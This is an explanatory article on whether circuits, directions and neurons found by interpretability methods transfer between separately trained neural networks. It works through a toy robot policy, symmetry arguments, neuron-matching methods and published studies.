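# Whether learned circuits transfer between separately trained policies

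## What does it mean for a circuit to transfer from one policy to another?

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks usually work on one network at a time. They look for a circuit, which is a small set of the network's components, with the connections between them, that causes a given behaviour. The network may be a policy, which is any trained network that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as a robot controller or a language model trained to act or to answer. Training the same kind of policy again produces different weights, and the second network may or may not contain the first one's circuit. This is hard to settle partly because "the same circuit" can mean the same neurons or different neurons that do the same job.

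In an imaginary example, a small robot drives across a room to a goal. Its policy has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. A researcher finds that three of them, numbers 12, 30 and 41, become active when something blocks the path, and that their connections to the output make the robot steer aside. These neurons and connections are the circuit, and the policy that contains them is the source policy. The researcher then trains a target policy on the same task with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The target policy also drives around obstacles, and the question is whether it uses the same circuit to do so.

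The case is invented, but two papers report related findings in real policies. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons in agents trained on a task with moving obstacles. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), adding a certain vector to a policy's activations often drew the agent to the top-right corner of its maze.

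Picturing the hidden layer as a space helps explain how a vector can steer a policy. At any moment the layer's activity is a list of 64 numbers, h, which is a point in 64 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In the source policy, the obstacle direction v has equal entries at positions 12, 30 and 41 and zeros elsewhere, and the obstacle signal is the dot product v·h. Several directions together span a subspace. The robot might need one direction for whether there is an obstacle and another for which side it is on.

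Two interventions test whether such a signal affects the robot's behavior. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation. The researcher can set the three neurons to zero or, with v scaled to length one, replace h by h − (v·h)v, which removes the obstacle signal and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If the robot now hits boxes that it used to avoid, it needed the signal. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input or in another network. The researcher records the three neurons while a box stands in the way, inserts those values while the robot drives down an empty corridor, and checks whether it swerves.

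The answer matters to anyone who wants to build on such a finding. Suppose an engineer writes a monitor that reads v·h and cuts the motors when the signal is high and the robot keeps driving. After the next training run, the same formula may pick up something unrelated to obstacles, and nothing would warn the engineer, because the formula still returns a number. Scientific claims based on one run may also fail to hold for the next. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) concludes that only repeated independent runs can separate robust features of a mechanism from accidents of one run. Even a change short of full retraining can disrupt transfer. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a sparse circuit did not always carry over cleanly between a base language model and its instruction-tuned variant. Reliable transfer would save a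 great deal of labour, because researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, as Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

### Four levels of transfer

*Behavioural transfer* means that the target policy shows the behaviour that the circuit explains in the source policy. We can check this without looking inside either network, by putting both robots in front of the same boxes and counting how often each steers aside. The test should go beyond the training conditions, since two policies can agree in every training room but behave differently in a longer corridor. A clear disagreement refutes behavioural transfer for that condition. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested networks beyond their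 training conditions in this way. They trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, to similar final error, then doubled the length of the trial or of the delay within it and measured how much the errors varied between networks.

*Anatomical transfer* means that the same components carry the behaviour in both policies. The strict version identifies components by position, so neurons 12, 30 and 41 must detect obstacles in the target too. For policies with different initial weights, such a match is mostly a matter of chance, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. The fairer version first looks for a one-to-one matching that pairs each source neuron with the target neuron whose activity resembles it most. Anatomical transfer then holds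 if ablating the three partner neurons stops the target from avoiding obstacles and ablating other trios does not. It fails if the target still avoids boxes after the partner neurons are ablated and other neurons turn out to be responsible. Three or more policies can also show *pair-specific neuron usage*, in which the neurons that policies A and B have in common differ from those that A and C have in common.

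*Subspace transfer* means that a direction or subspace from the source carries the same variable in the target. If the two policies share coordinates, one can apply v to the target directly. Otherwise one needs an alignment map, which is a permutation, rotation or other linear map fitted to translate one network's activations into the other's. The researcher fits the map on ordinary driving, translates v, and checks on fresh observations whether the translated direction separates blocked paths from free ones about as well as a direction fitted inside the target. A result near chance refutes the claim if the target has its own obstacle direction. A success is weaker evidence the more freedom the map has. *Arnold* (2025) makes this kind of claim about muscle-control policies, reporting that their low-dimensional control subspaces changed with the task but not with the policy.

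*Functional transfer* means that corresponding parts play the same causal role, whichever neurons they consist of. Only intervention can show this. Ablating the target's candidate part should bring back the collisions and leave the rest of the driving intact, and patching in that part's activity recorded when an obstacle was present should make the robot swerve in an empty corridor. A more demanding test patches in the source's activity, translated into the target's coordinates. If the target avoids boxes by hugging the wall, it may have no part that detects them, and the interventions will then have no matching effect. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) uses an early version of this idea. It splits the second-to-last layer of each control network into ten groups of neurons, removes one group at a time, records the change in output on 24 images, and clusters the groups across training runs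 by their effects. Groups with similar effects count as analogues even if the networks differ inside.

The four names are an organising scheme, not an established standard. No published study of reinforcement-learned policies appears to use the behavioural, anatomical and functional labels as a set, but some of the vocabulary is already in use. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses "functional transfer" for transplants between fine-tuned language models, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports many circuit structures for one function.

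The closest framework is that of Huang and colleagues, who compared 3,400 recurrent networks by behaviour, neural dynamics and weights. Their weight distance is the smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all permutations P of the neurons, where W₁ and W₂ are the two networks' recurrent weights. This is a matched anatomical comparison, but of whole networks rather than circuits. For dynamics, they fit a linear operator A to each network's activity over time and take the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over rotations and reflections C. This measure comes closest to the subspace level. Neither distance involves an intervention, so the framework has no counterpart to the functional level. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, a difference that a single similarity score for the whole network would have hidden.

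### Why matching behaviour settles so little

Sun and Toneva show clearly that models can behave alike while using different mechanisms. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and compare it with the right answer, and two count, looking for duplicates. They made 100 transformers from each algorithm, and all 600 scored above 96%. Accuracy could not distinguish the sorting models from the counting models, but their internal representations did. On a scale where 1 means that representations cannot distinguish two sets of models, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

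These networks were built by hand, and training might not produce such variety. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) stresses that on many tasks from neuroscience, separately trained networks converge on effectively the same minimal solution. Matching behaviour is therefore some evidence of a shared mechanism, and that evidence is stronger when the task allows fewer workable solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) likewise treats the range of solutions as mainly a property of the task.

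Different behaviour doesn't reliably indicate different internals either. In *Agent Embeddings* (2018), networks that balanced a pole well chose different actions, yet their representations were more alike than their actions would suggest. For example, one network can push left-right-left-right while another pushes right-left-right-left, and both will keep the pole up despite disagreeing at every step.

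Matching neurons between two networks does not guarantee that a circuit will work after transfer, either. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes models built on the wiring of individual flies' sense of heading, in which each model's trained parameters were moved to the other flies' wiring using one-to-one neuron maps. The models' median heading error was 0.3 to 1.6 degrees on their own wiring. After the move, the median error for each pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

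### How similar are "similar conditions"?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Varying these and the training algorithm gives a rough ordering of comparisons between policies, from closest to loosest.

1. The same starting weights. Two runs begin from identical random weights, with the same data and algorithm, and only the data order or the sampling noise differs. Neuron 12 is the same neuron in both at the outset.
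2. A shared pretrained base. Developers fine-tune one pretrained model twice, on different data or towards different goals. The two results still have a common set of coordinates.
3. A new seed only. Architecture, data and algorithm stay fixed, but the initial weights are fresh, and neuron numbers no longer correspond.
4. New data or a new training algorithm. An example is an image network trained on Places365 in place of ImageNet.
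5. A new architecture, which in practice often brings new data with it. Sun and Toneva compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where earlier work had found different circuits. Their score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which maps circuits from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a 3-billion one, found correspondences that were only partly reusable.

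The order of these grades is not strict. Two fine-tuned copies of a language model may well end up more similar than two runs from the same random weights, since pretraining has already formed most of what the copies contain. In reinforcement learning, a new seed also changes the training data, because a policy's own actions determine which observations it trains on. A transfer result still means little without its grade, since success between two fine-tunes of one model doesn't show whether the circuit would also transfer to a model trained from a new seed.

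### Convergent learning and the universality hypothesis

Before the current interest in circuits, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks that differ only in their random initial weights learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers, which reached almost identical accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%), and tried to pair up their neurons. Many neurons had close partners, but some features appeared in only one network. Groups of neurons in different networks tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the individual neurons spanning them differed. In the terms used above, behaviour matched, subspaces often matched, and anatomy matched in part. They compared neurons by correlated activity and did not intervene on them, so they did not test functional transfer.

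Olah and colleagues generalized the idea into what is now known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors in four image architectures, but called their evidence "anecdotal". Proving the hypothesis, they wrote, would require showing that the same features, and not merely correlated ones, form across many models, and then that the same weight structure connects them. A fur detector and a dog detector often fire together, for example, but are different features. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing.

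In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. *Strong universality* holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* holds that common principles exist, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, for example to find the single reshuffling of five objects that has the same effect as two reshufflings in a row. In their analysis, every network used the same general algorithm, which turns the elements into matrices and multiplies them, but the choice of matrices varied with the seed. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The result shows that strong universality can fail, but not how often it does, because a mathematical group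 offers several interchangeable solutions and a navigation task may not.

In the robot example, strong universality predicts that the target policy has recognisably the same obstacle detector as the source policy, at least after matching or alignment. Weak universality predicts only that the target policy has some detector with the same role.

### Trott's five axes

Trott instead lists five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond. He wrote the list for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text, but it also applies to other components.

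| Trott's axis | What the two circuits share | Nearest level of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same function, wherever the parts sit | Functional |
| Positional | The same layer, or the same relative depth | Anatomical, by position |
| Relational | Similar links to other components | Partly anatomical, partly functional |
| Configurational | A similar geometric arrangement in weights or activations | Subspace for activations, anatomical for weights |
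| Developmental | Emergence at a similar point in training | None |

The four levels only partly match Trott's axes. The positional axis is coarser than a neuron-by-neuron match because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but its layer can matter, since early and late layers may do different kinds of work. The developmental axis has no counterpart because the four levels compare finished policies. Behavioural transfer has no matching axis because Trott starts from mechanisms rather than the whole model's behaviour.

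In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott regards similar function as the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. His knock-out test disables each circuit and checks whether the models' behaviour changes in similar ways. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence. In his own trial, one simple kind of attention head appeared at closely matching times in language models with different seeds, but its location was less consistent. He measured only what the heads attended to, so the trial did not test function.

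## How can two policies share a direction but use different neurons?

Training adjusts a policy's weights only according to how they affect its output. If two settings of the weights give the same output on every input, they score equally on the training objective, and chance decides which of them a run reaches. Networks have a vast number of such settings, the simplest of which differ only in the order of the neurons.

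### Reordering the hidden neurons

Take the robot's hidden layer of 64 neurons. Let x be the observation, W₁ the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and s the activation function, which each neuron applies to its own input. The policy's output is W₂ s(W₁x). For any permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a list,

W₂ s(W₁x) = W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x).

On the right-hand side, P moves each neuron's incoming weights to a new position. Because s acts on each entry separately, reordering the entries before applying s gives the same result as reordering them afterward: s(PW₁x) = P s(W₁x). Pᵀ then restores the original order, so the output is unchanged. Sixty-four neurons can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and a run with fresh initial weights can end in any of them.

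Li and Shen (2026) write out the same rule for transformers, the networks behind current language models, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Reordering a transformer's attention heads also leaves its output unchanged, because each attention layer sums the outputs of its heads. Within each head, attention depends on comparing queries with keys, so multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix changes nothing if the key weights are multiplied by the corresponding inverse. A single query channel therefore has no fixed meaning, although the product of queries and keys does. Some ways of encoding word position limit which matrices can be used.

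Rotating the hidden layer, however, can change what the network computes, because a rotation mixes neurons and the activation function then acts on the mixtures. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1 and apply ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. They output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only invertible linear transformations that can be applied before ReLU and undone by a linear transformation after it are permutations combined with positive rescalings of single neurons, such as doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. So we can reorder and rescale the neurons in a ReLU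 layer without changing what the network computes, but we can't mix them.

### Rotating a linear stream

Many networks also have places where no activation function acts directly. The best-known example is a transformer's residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix of weights and adds to it through another.

Let R be any rotation. If every layer writes Ru instead of u, the stream holds Rh instead of h. If every reader also replaces its weight vector w with Rw, it gets (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, as before, so nothing downstream changes. The signal that lay along the direction d now lies along Rd.

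In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream of a trained language model. The loss rose on average by a tiny amount compared with its baseline of about 3.02, and by much less than it varies between models trained from different seeds.

A rotation disturbs the coordinates far more than a permutation does. A permutation only renumbers them, whereas a random rotation makes every new coordinate a mixture of all the old ones. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a signal that was on one coordinate typically has only about 3% of its size on each new one. A list of "the ten most important coordinates" is then meaningless in the rotated model, although users would notice no difference in how the model behaves.

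### What limits rotation in practice

Transformers usually rescale the stream before a layer reads it, and this step can depend on the choice of axes. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 2, a rotation by 45 degrees turns those gains into a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.5 off it, so each coordinate no longer has its own separate gain.

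In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that when the gains differ, the only rotations and reflections that keep RMSNorm in its original form are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. In five public RMSNorm models, Sweeney found no two coordinates whose gains agreed at every layer. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so their signs must all flip together.

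The signs are easy to overlook, but omitting them can make the transfer fail completely. Sweeney relabelled the stream of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, then transferred a small set of add-on weights trained to classify sentiment. With the right order and signs, accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the relabelling. With the right order but no signs, it was 0.523, about the same as without the add-on.

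However, one can multiply the gains into the weights that read the normalised stream and then set the gains themselves to 1. The model's output stays the same, and every rotation becomes available again. Li and Shen do this before they align two models, with an extra centring step for LayerNorm. So the gains only limit how one may relabel the model as stored, and they don't prevent a second training run from arriving at a rotated solution.

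The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter more. Nothing in a transformer's design seemed to single out individual coordinates of the stream, yet Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. They trained a version whose normalisation treats all orientations alike, and the extremes were at least as strong. They then trained models that rotated every vector on its way into and out of the stream. These models performed about as well as the ordinary one, but the extremes disappeared from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extremes remained in the coordinates in which the layers computed.

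This counts against rounding errors as the cause and leaves Adam, a widely used optimiser, as the main candidate. Adam divides the change in each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (2, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1, whichever coordinates we use. Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12) and Adam again takes the step (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the old coordinates. Adam has moved the weights in a different direction only because the axes were different.

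Elhage and colleagues call their conclusion provisional, and they did not train a model without Adam. According to a follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterward gives the same model as no rotation under gradient descent, but a different model under Adam. Sweeney reaches a matching result by algebra. AdamW, a variant of Adam, stores a running average of squared gradients for each weight, and only reorderings and sign flips keep those averages intact.

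Coordinates still aren't comparable between seeds, because initial weights are random and no coordinate has a special role in advance. Adam may push a strong signal onto coordinate 17 in one run and coordinate 903 in the next. The pull towards the axes also seems to be partial. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine language models from different seeds, and the rotations that best mapped their streams onto one another looked random.

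### Different neurons with the same sum

Two policies that differ only by reordering or rotation are the same network in different coordinates. Two policies can also send the same vector to the next layer when their neurons contribute differently to it, because the vector is the sum of those contributions, and many different sets of contributions have the same sum.

Let d and e be two perpendicular directions of length one. Three policies, A, B and C, each have four neurons that output 1 when an obstacle appears and 0 otherwise. Every neuron multiplies its output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. The robot's score for steering aside is the component of the total along d.

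- Policy A writes d from neuron 1 and d from neuron 2. Neurons 3 and 4 write nothing.
- Policy B writes d from neuron 3 and d from neuron 4. Neurons 1 and 2 write nothing.
- Policy C writes 0.5d + e, 0.5d − e, 0.5d + e and 0.5d − e from neurons 1 to 4.

The e terms cancel in policy C, so its total is 2d, as in the other two policies. All three have a steering score of 2, but they differ under ablation.

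| Policy | Intact | Without neurons 1 and 2 | Without neurons 3 and 4 | Without direction d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who found the circuit in A and then ablated neurons 1 and 2 in B would see no effect, and might conclude that B avoids obstacles by some other means. In C, the same test would halve the score, which would look like a partial match. Removing direction d brings the score to zero in every policy.

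This is the simplest case of pair-specific neuron usage. Policies A and B share no working neurons, A and C share neurons 1 and 2, and B and C share neurons 3 and 4. Someone who studied only A and C might well report neurons 1 and 2 as the core of the circuit, which would be wrong because neither is a working neuron in B.

A and B differ only in how their neurons are numbered. Swapping neuron 1 with 3 and neuron 2 with 4 turns A into B. No permutation turns A into C, because C's neurons write vectors that no neuron in A writes. Rotating the stream doesn't turn A into C either, because A's vectors all lie on one line while C's span a plane, and no rotation turns a line into a plane. So A and B show anatomical transfer after matching, A and C do not, and all three pairs show subspace transfer.

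A and C differ in their outgoing weights, but recordings of activity would not reveal this, because all of their neurons fire at the same moments and with the same strength. In C, it also matters which neurons are ablated. Ablating neurons 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1 and a total of d. Ablating neurons 1 and 3 also leaves a score of 1, but the total is d − 2e, so the stream has a component along e that it never had before. If some other part of the policy uses e to set the robot's speed, the robot will also change speed, and the researcher may wrongly attribute that change to the obstacle circuit.

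Training produces such rearrangements, at least in small networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied layers that represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to respond to several features. They trained pairs of small networks, differing only in their seed, to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. They then matched each neuron with the neuron in the other network that combined the features both networks represented in the most similar way. Almost every neuron's correlation with its best match was below 0.5.

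Their mathematical analysis explains why scores can be this low even when the features are the same. Suppose one network combines features 1 and 2 in its first neuron and features 3 and 4 in its second, while the other network combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. The best-matched neurons then share only one feature. If the features are unrelated and equally weighted, these neurons correlate at 0.5, although the two layers may represent the same features overall. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes three features equally in every neuron, the best correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

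Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. When they compared these features instead of the neurons, the matching scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. The scores fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks in that pair had few features in common. Comparing features also gave higher scores in the deep layers of image classifiers trained from different seeds. These results support the idea that networks trained from different seeds can share features but arrange them differently among neurons. They don't show that the features do the same job, because the team only compared activity and did no ablation or patching.

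### When can directions be compared directly?

The example worked because all three policies used the same coordinates. Suppose policy R is policy A with its stream rotated so that d becomes e. R writes e from neurons 1 and 2, and its steering score is the component along e. R behaves exactly like A, but removing d from it has no effect. A researcher who tested only d would conclude that the obstacle direction had failed to transfer. An alignment map that takes d to e would correct the mistake.

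Shared output weights can make a map unnecessary. A, B and C use the same weights to turn the stream into a steering score, so d has the same meaning in each. Two robots with the same motors still need the same output weights for a hidden direction to have a common meaning. The first output may drive the left wheel in both, which makes their actions comparable, but each policy may have learned its own weights for turning hidden activity into those actions.

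McCann tested whether steering vectors transfer between small transformers that share input and output weights. Each network takes a string of brackets and outputs how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is still valid. Four networks used the trained input and output weights of a first network, kept frozen, and differed from it only in the weights between them. McCann computed three steering vectors in the first network, each the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, and added them unchanged to the other four.

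The vector for nesting depth had 1.02 times its original effect in the other networks at one of the strengths tested. All the networks share the output weights that read depth from that direction, so they had to represent depth along it. A vector that suppressed the signal for invalid strings needed about four times its original strength. At low strength, a third vector, for a signal about closing brackets, had no effect in its own network but cut an accuracy measure by 0.183 in the others. Shared output weights therefore fix the directions they read, but the rest of the layer can differ between networks.

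None of the vectors worked when the models shared nothing. McCann took vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one of the nine language models and added them to others trained from different seeds. They changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure counts any change in the output, so it shows that the vectors disrupted the other models, but not that they had the opposite effect. McCann is an independent researcher working alone, and the models are small by current standards, with about 70 million parameters.

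Researchers can also skip the map in the other common case, when the models share a base model. Sweeney matched the coordinates of several pretrained language models with those of their own fine-tuned or further-trained descendants, and between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates matched best at the same position. These match rates were distinct enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all of its coordinates matched that model's at the same position, compared with 91.5% for a sibling from the same family and 0.2% for a model from the previous generation.

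Using the inherited coordinates unchanged also worked about as well as fitting a new map. When Sweeney moved add-on weights this way from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the base model, they raised accuracy on a sentiment task from 0.549 to 0.844, compared with 0.845 for the best fitted map. No reordering of coordinates worked nearly as well between separately pretrained models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, even Sweeney's best reordering, with sign flips allowed, predicted new activations worse than a constant guess.

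Two models can share coordinates and still rely on different neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 most important neurons for a task in a base language model with the 200 most important in its instruction-tuned version. Across two models and three tasks (refusing requests, naming capitals and making verbs agree with their subjects), the two lists shared between 8.5% and 29% of their neurons. That is far more than two random draws of 200 would share in models with well over a hundred thousand neurons, but most of the list still changed. The important neurons remained concentrated in the same late layers. Some of the difference may come from the cut-off at 200, since a neuron near the boundary can drop off the list after a small change. A shared base guarantees only that neuron 12 in one model corresponds to neuron 12 in the other, so researchers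 still have to test whether it has the same function in both.

Two policies are less likely to keep the same hidden coordinates if they share only a random initialization than if they share a pretrained base. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single training run of a 70-million-parameter model. A sparse autoencoder trained at one step reconstructed the activations at the other worse than a constant would have, and a fitted rotation removed most of the added error. If coordinates can drift that far within one run, two runs from the same initial weights may also drift apart from each other. There is no reason to expect policies with different seeds and their own output weights to share hidden coordinates, so comparing their directions first requires an alignment map.

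### A brain-to-speech decoder

Judging by its title, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* might be a real case of the A, B, C pattern. Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) studied a decoder, a network that turns recordings from electrodes inside the brain into speech. The recordings come from one participant, who spoke 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, silently mimed them and imagined them, twice in each condition. The decoder has an early convolutional layer of 64 units, which picks up short patterns in the signal, and a later recurrent stage with 512 output units, which combines information over longer stretches.

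They used activation patching. To test whether spoken sentences could help decode mimed ones, for example, they ran the spoken and mimed recordings of the same sentence through a decoder trained on mimed speech. They then replaced the activity of selected decoder neurons during the mimed recording with the same neurons' activity during the spoken one, and measured the change in correlation between the decoded sound and the true sound. The three conditions give six pairs of source and target.

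Replacing any single neuron had little effect, changing the correlation by about 0.0001 on average in all six pairs and both layers. Replacing small groups of the best neurons improved the decoding of mimed and imagined speech, most of all when the replacement activity came from speaking aloud. Replacing more neurons made the result worse again. No replacement improved the decoding of spoken sentences.

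The researchers held the target condition fixed and asked whether the two possible sources relied on the same neurons. They took a list of top neurons for each source and divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. They then compared this overlap with that of randomly drawn lists. In the convolutional layer, the overlap was at or below chance. In the recurrent layer, it was roughly five to eight times chance and settled at around 0.3 to 0.4. For mimed targets, it reached about 0.8 on the shortest lists before settling between 0.4 and 0.6. So the neurons that mattered in the convolutional layer depended on the pair of conditions, as they depend on the pair of policies in the A, B, C example, while the recurrent layer used many of the same neurons for both sources.

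However, the study doesn't compare separately trained networks. For each target condition, both recordings pass through the same decoder, trained on that condition, so neuron 12 is the same neuron in both. The split between the layers is therefore across kinds of input, and it isn't evidence about networks trained from different seeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026), an earlier study with the same recordings and a similar decoder, also patched activity within one fixed model.

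The later study does not identify a shared direction either. The researchers inferred a "shared causal subspace" from the overlap of neuron lists, and did not fit a direction or remove one. Policies A and B have the same direction but no overlap in their neuron lists, so the convolutional layer could also have a common direction despite its lack of overlap. In the recurrent layer, the neurons on both lists may not carry anything that spoken and imagined speech have in common. If a neuron's own activity during mimed speech harms the decoding, replacing it with activity from either source may help, and the neuron will then appear on both lists.

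## Do the same neurons and attention heads do the same job in separately trained networks?

A description of a circuit usually names particular neurons or attention heads, so the most literal kind of transfer would be finding the same ones in a separately trained network. To test for this, researchers have to match components of the source network with components of the target, then check whether the matched components do the same job. Most published work covers only the matching, and the results depend heavily on the method used.

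### Pairing neurons by their activity

The usual method is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate their neurons. For the robots, the researcher would record a few thousand observations and feed them to both policies, because two policies that drive freely see different things. If a and b are the activations of a source neuron and a target neuron, with means μ and standard deviations σ, their Pearson correlation is

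ρ = mean[(a − μₐ)(b − μ_b)] / (σₐσ_b).

The correlation ρ between two neurons equals 1 if their outputs rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Doubling a neuron's output leaves ρ unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of ReLU neurons doesn't affect the comparison.

The correlations alone don't determine the pairing. Suppose two source neurons and two target neurons correlate as follows.

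| | Target neuron 5 | Target neuron 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Source neuron 12 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Source neuron 30 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

- Under the *best match* rule, each source neuron takes its closest target neuron. Neurons 12 and 30 both take neuron 5, and neuron 9 has no partner.
- Under *one-to-one matching*, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation without trying every possible order. It pairs 12 with 9 and 30 with 5, for a total of 1.65. The other pairing would total 1.10.
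- Under the *mutual best match* rule, a pair counts only if each neuron is the other's closest. This leaves 12 with 5 and nothing else.

If two layers are the same size, the Hungarian algorithm gives every neuron a partner, even neurons with no real counterpart, so the researcher still has to decide how high a correlation counts as a match. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues had already used one-to-one matching in their 2015 study.

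### Comparing lists of important neurons

To compare circuits, a researcher can rank the neurons in each policy by how much ablating each one changes the behaviour, and take the top k from each. She then uses the matching to map the source policy's list to neurons in the target policy, and counts how many appear on both lists. The *Jaccard overlap* is that count divided by the number of distinct neurons across the two lists. It ranges from 0 when the lists share no neurons to 1 when they are identical.

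Two random lists of k neurons out of n share k²/n neurons on average by chance, because each neuron on one list has a k/n chance of being on the other. For lists of 32 neurons out of 512, that is 2 shared neurons and a Jaccard overlap of 2/62, or about 0.03. About one pair of random lists in 25 shares five or more. Longer lists overlap more. Lists of 128 out of 512 share 32 neurons on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14.

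The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to appear on the list. If the important neurons in both policies all come from the same block of 128, two random lists of 32 from that block share 8 neurons on average, four times the chance level for the whole network. A researcher who used the whole-network level as the baseline would mistake this overlap for a shared circuit, although it shows only that both policies rely on the same block.

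Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so two policies trained from different starting weights could contain identical circuits in differently numbered neurons. Unless the neurons are first matched between the policies, their lists of circuit neurons could overlap only as much as expected by chance. For the robot's three obstacle neurons out of 64, the expected overlap by chance is 3²/64, or 0.14 neurons.

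If two policies start from identical weights, however, a neuron may keep a similar role in both if training changes its connections little. Even before neurons are matched, the overlap in their index numbers can then be well above chance, but it may be due more to the starting weights than to the task. Training a third policy from different starting weights helps to separate the two explanations. If its list of neurons overlaps just as much after matching, the task probably favours such neurons whatever the starting weights.

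### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted the neurons shared by five GPT2-medium models trained from different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), correlated the activations of each feed-forward neuron in one model with those of every feed-forward neuron in the other four, and recorded its best match in each.

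With so many candidates, some correlations will be fairly high even if individual neurons have no special meaning, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which acts roughly as a rotation and replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They then found the best match among the mixtures and subtracted its correlation from that of the best match among the real neurons. If a layer's features lay along arbitrary directions, the mixtures would match as well as the real neurons, and the difference would be near zero. They averaged this difference over the four models and counted a neuron as universal if the average, its *excess correlation*, was above 0.5.

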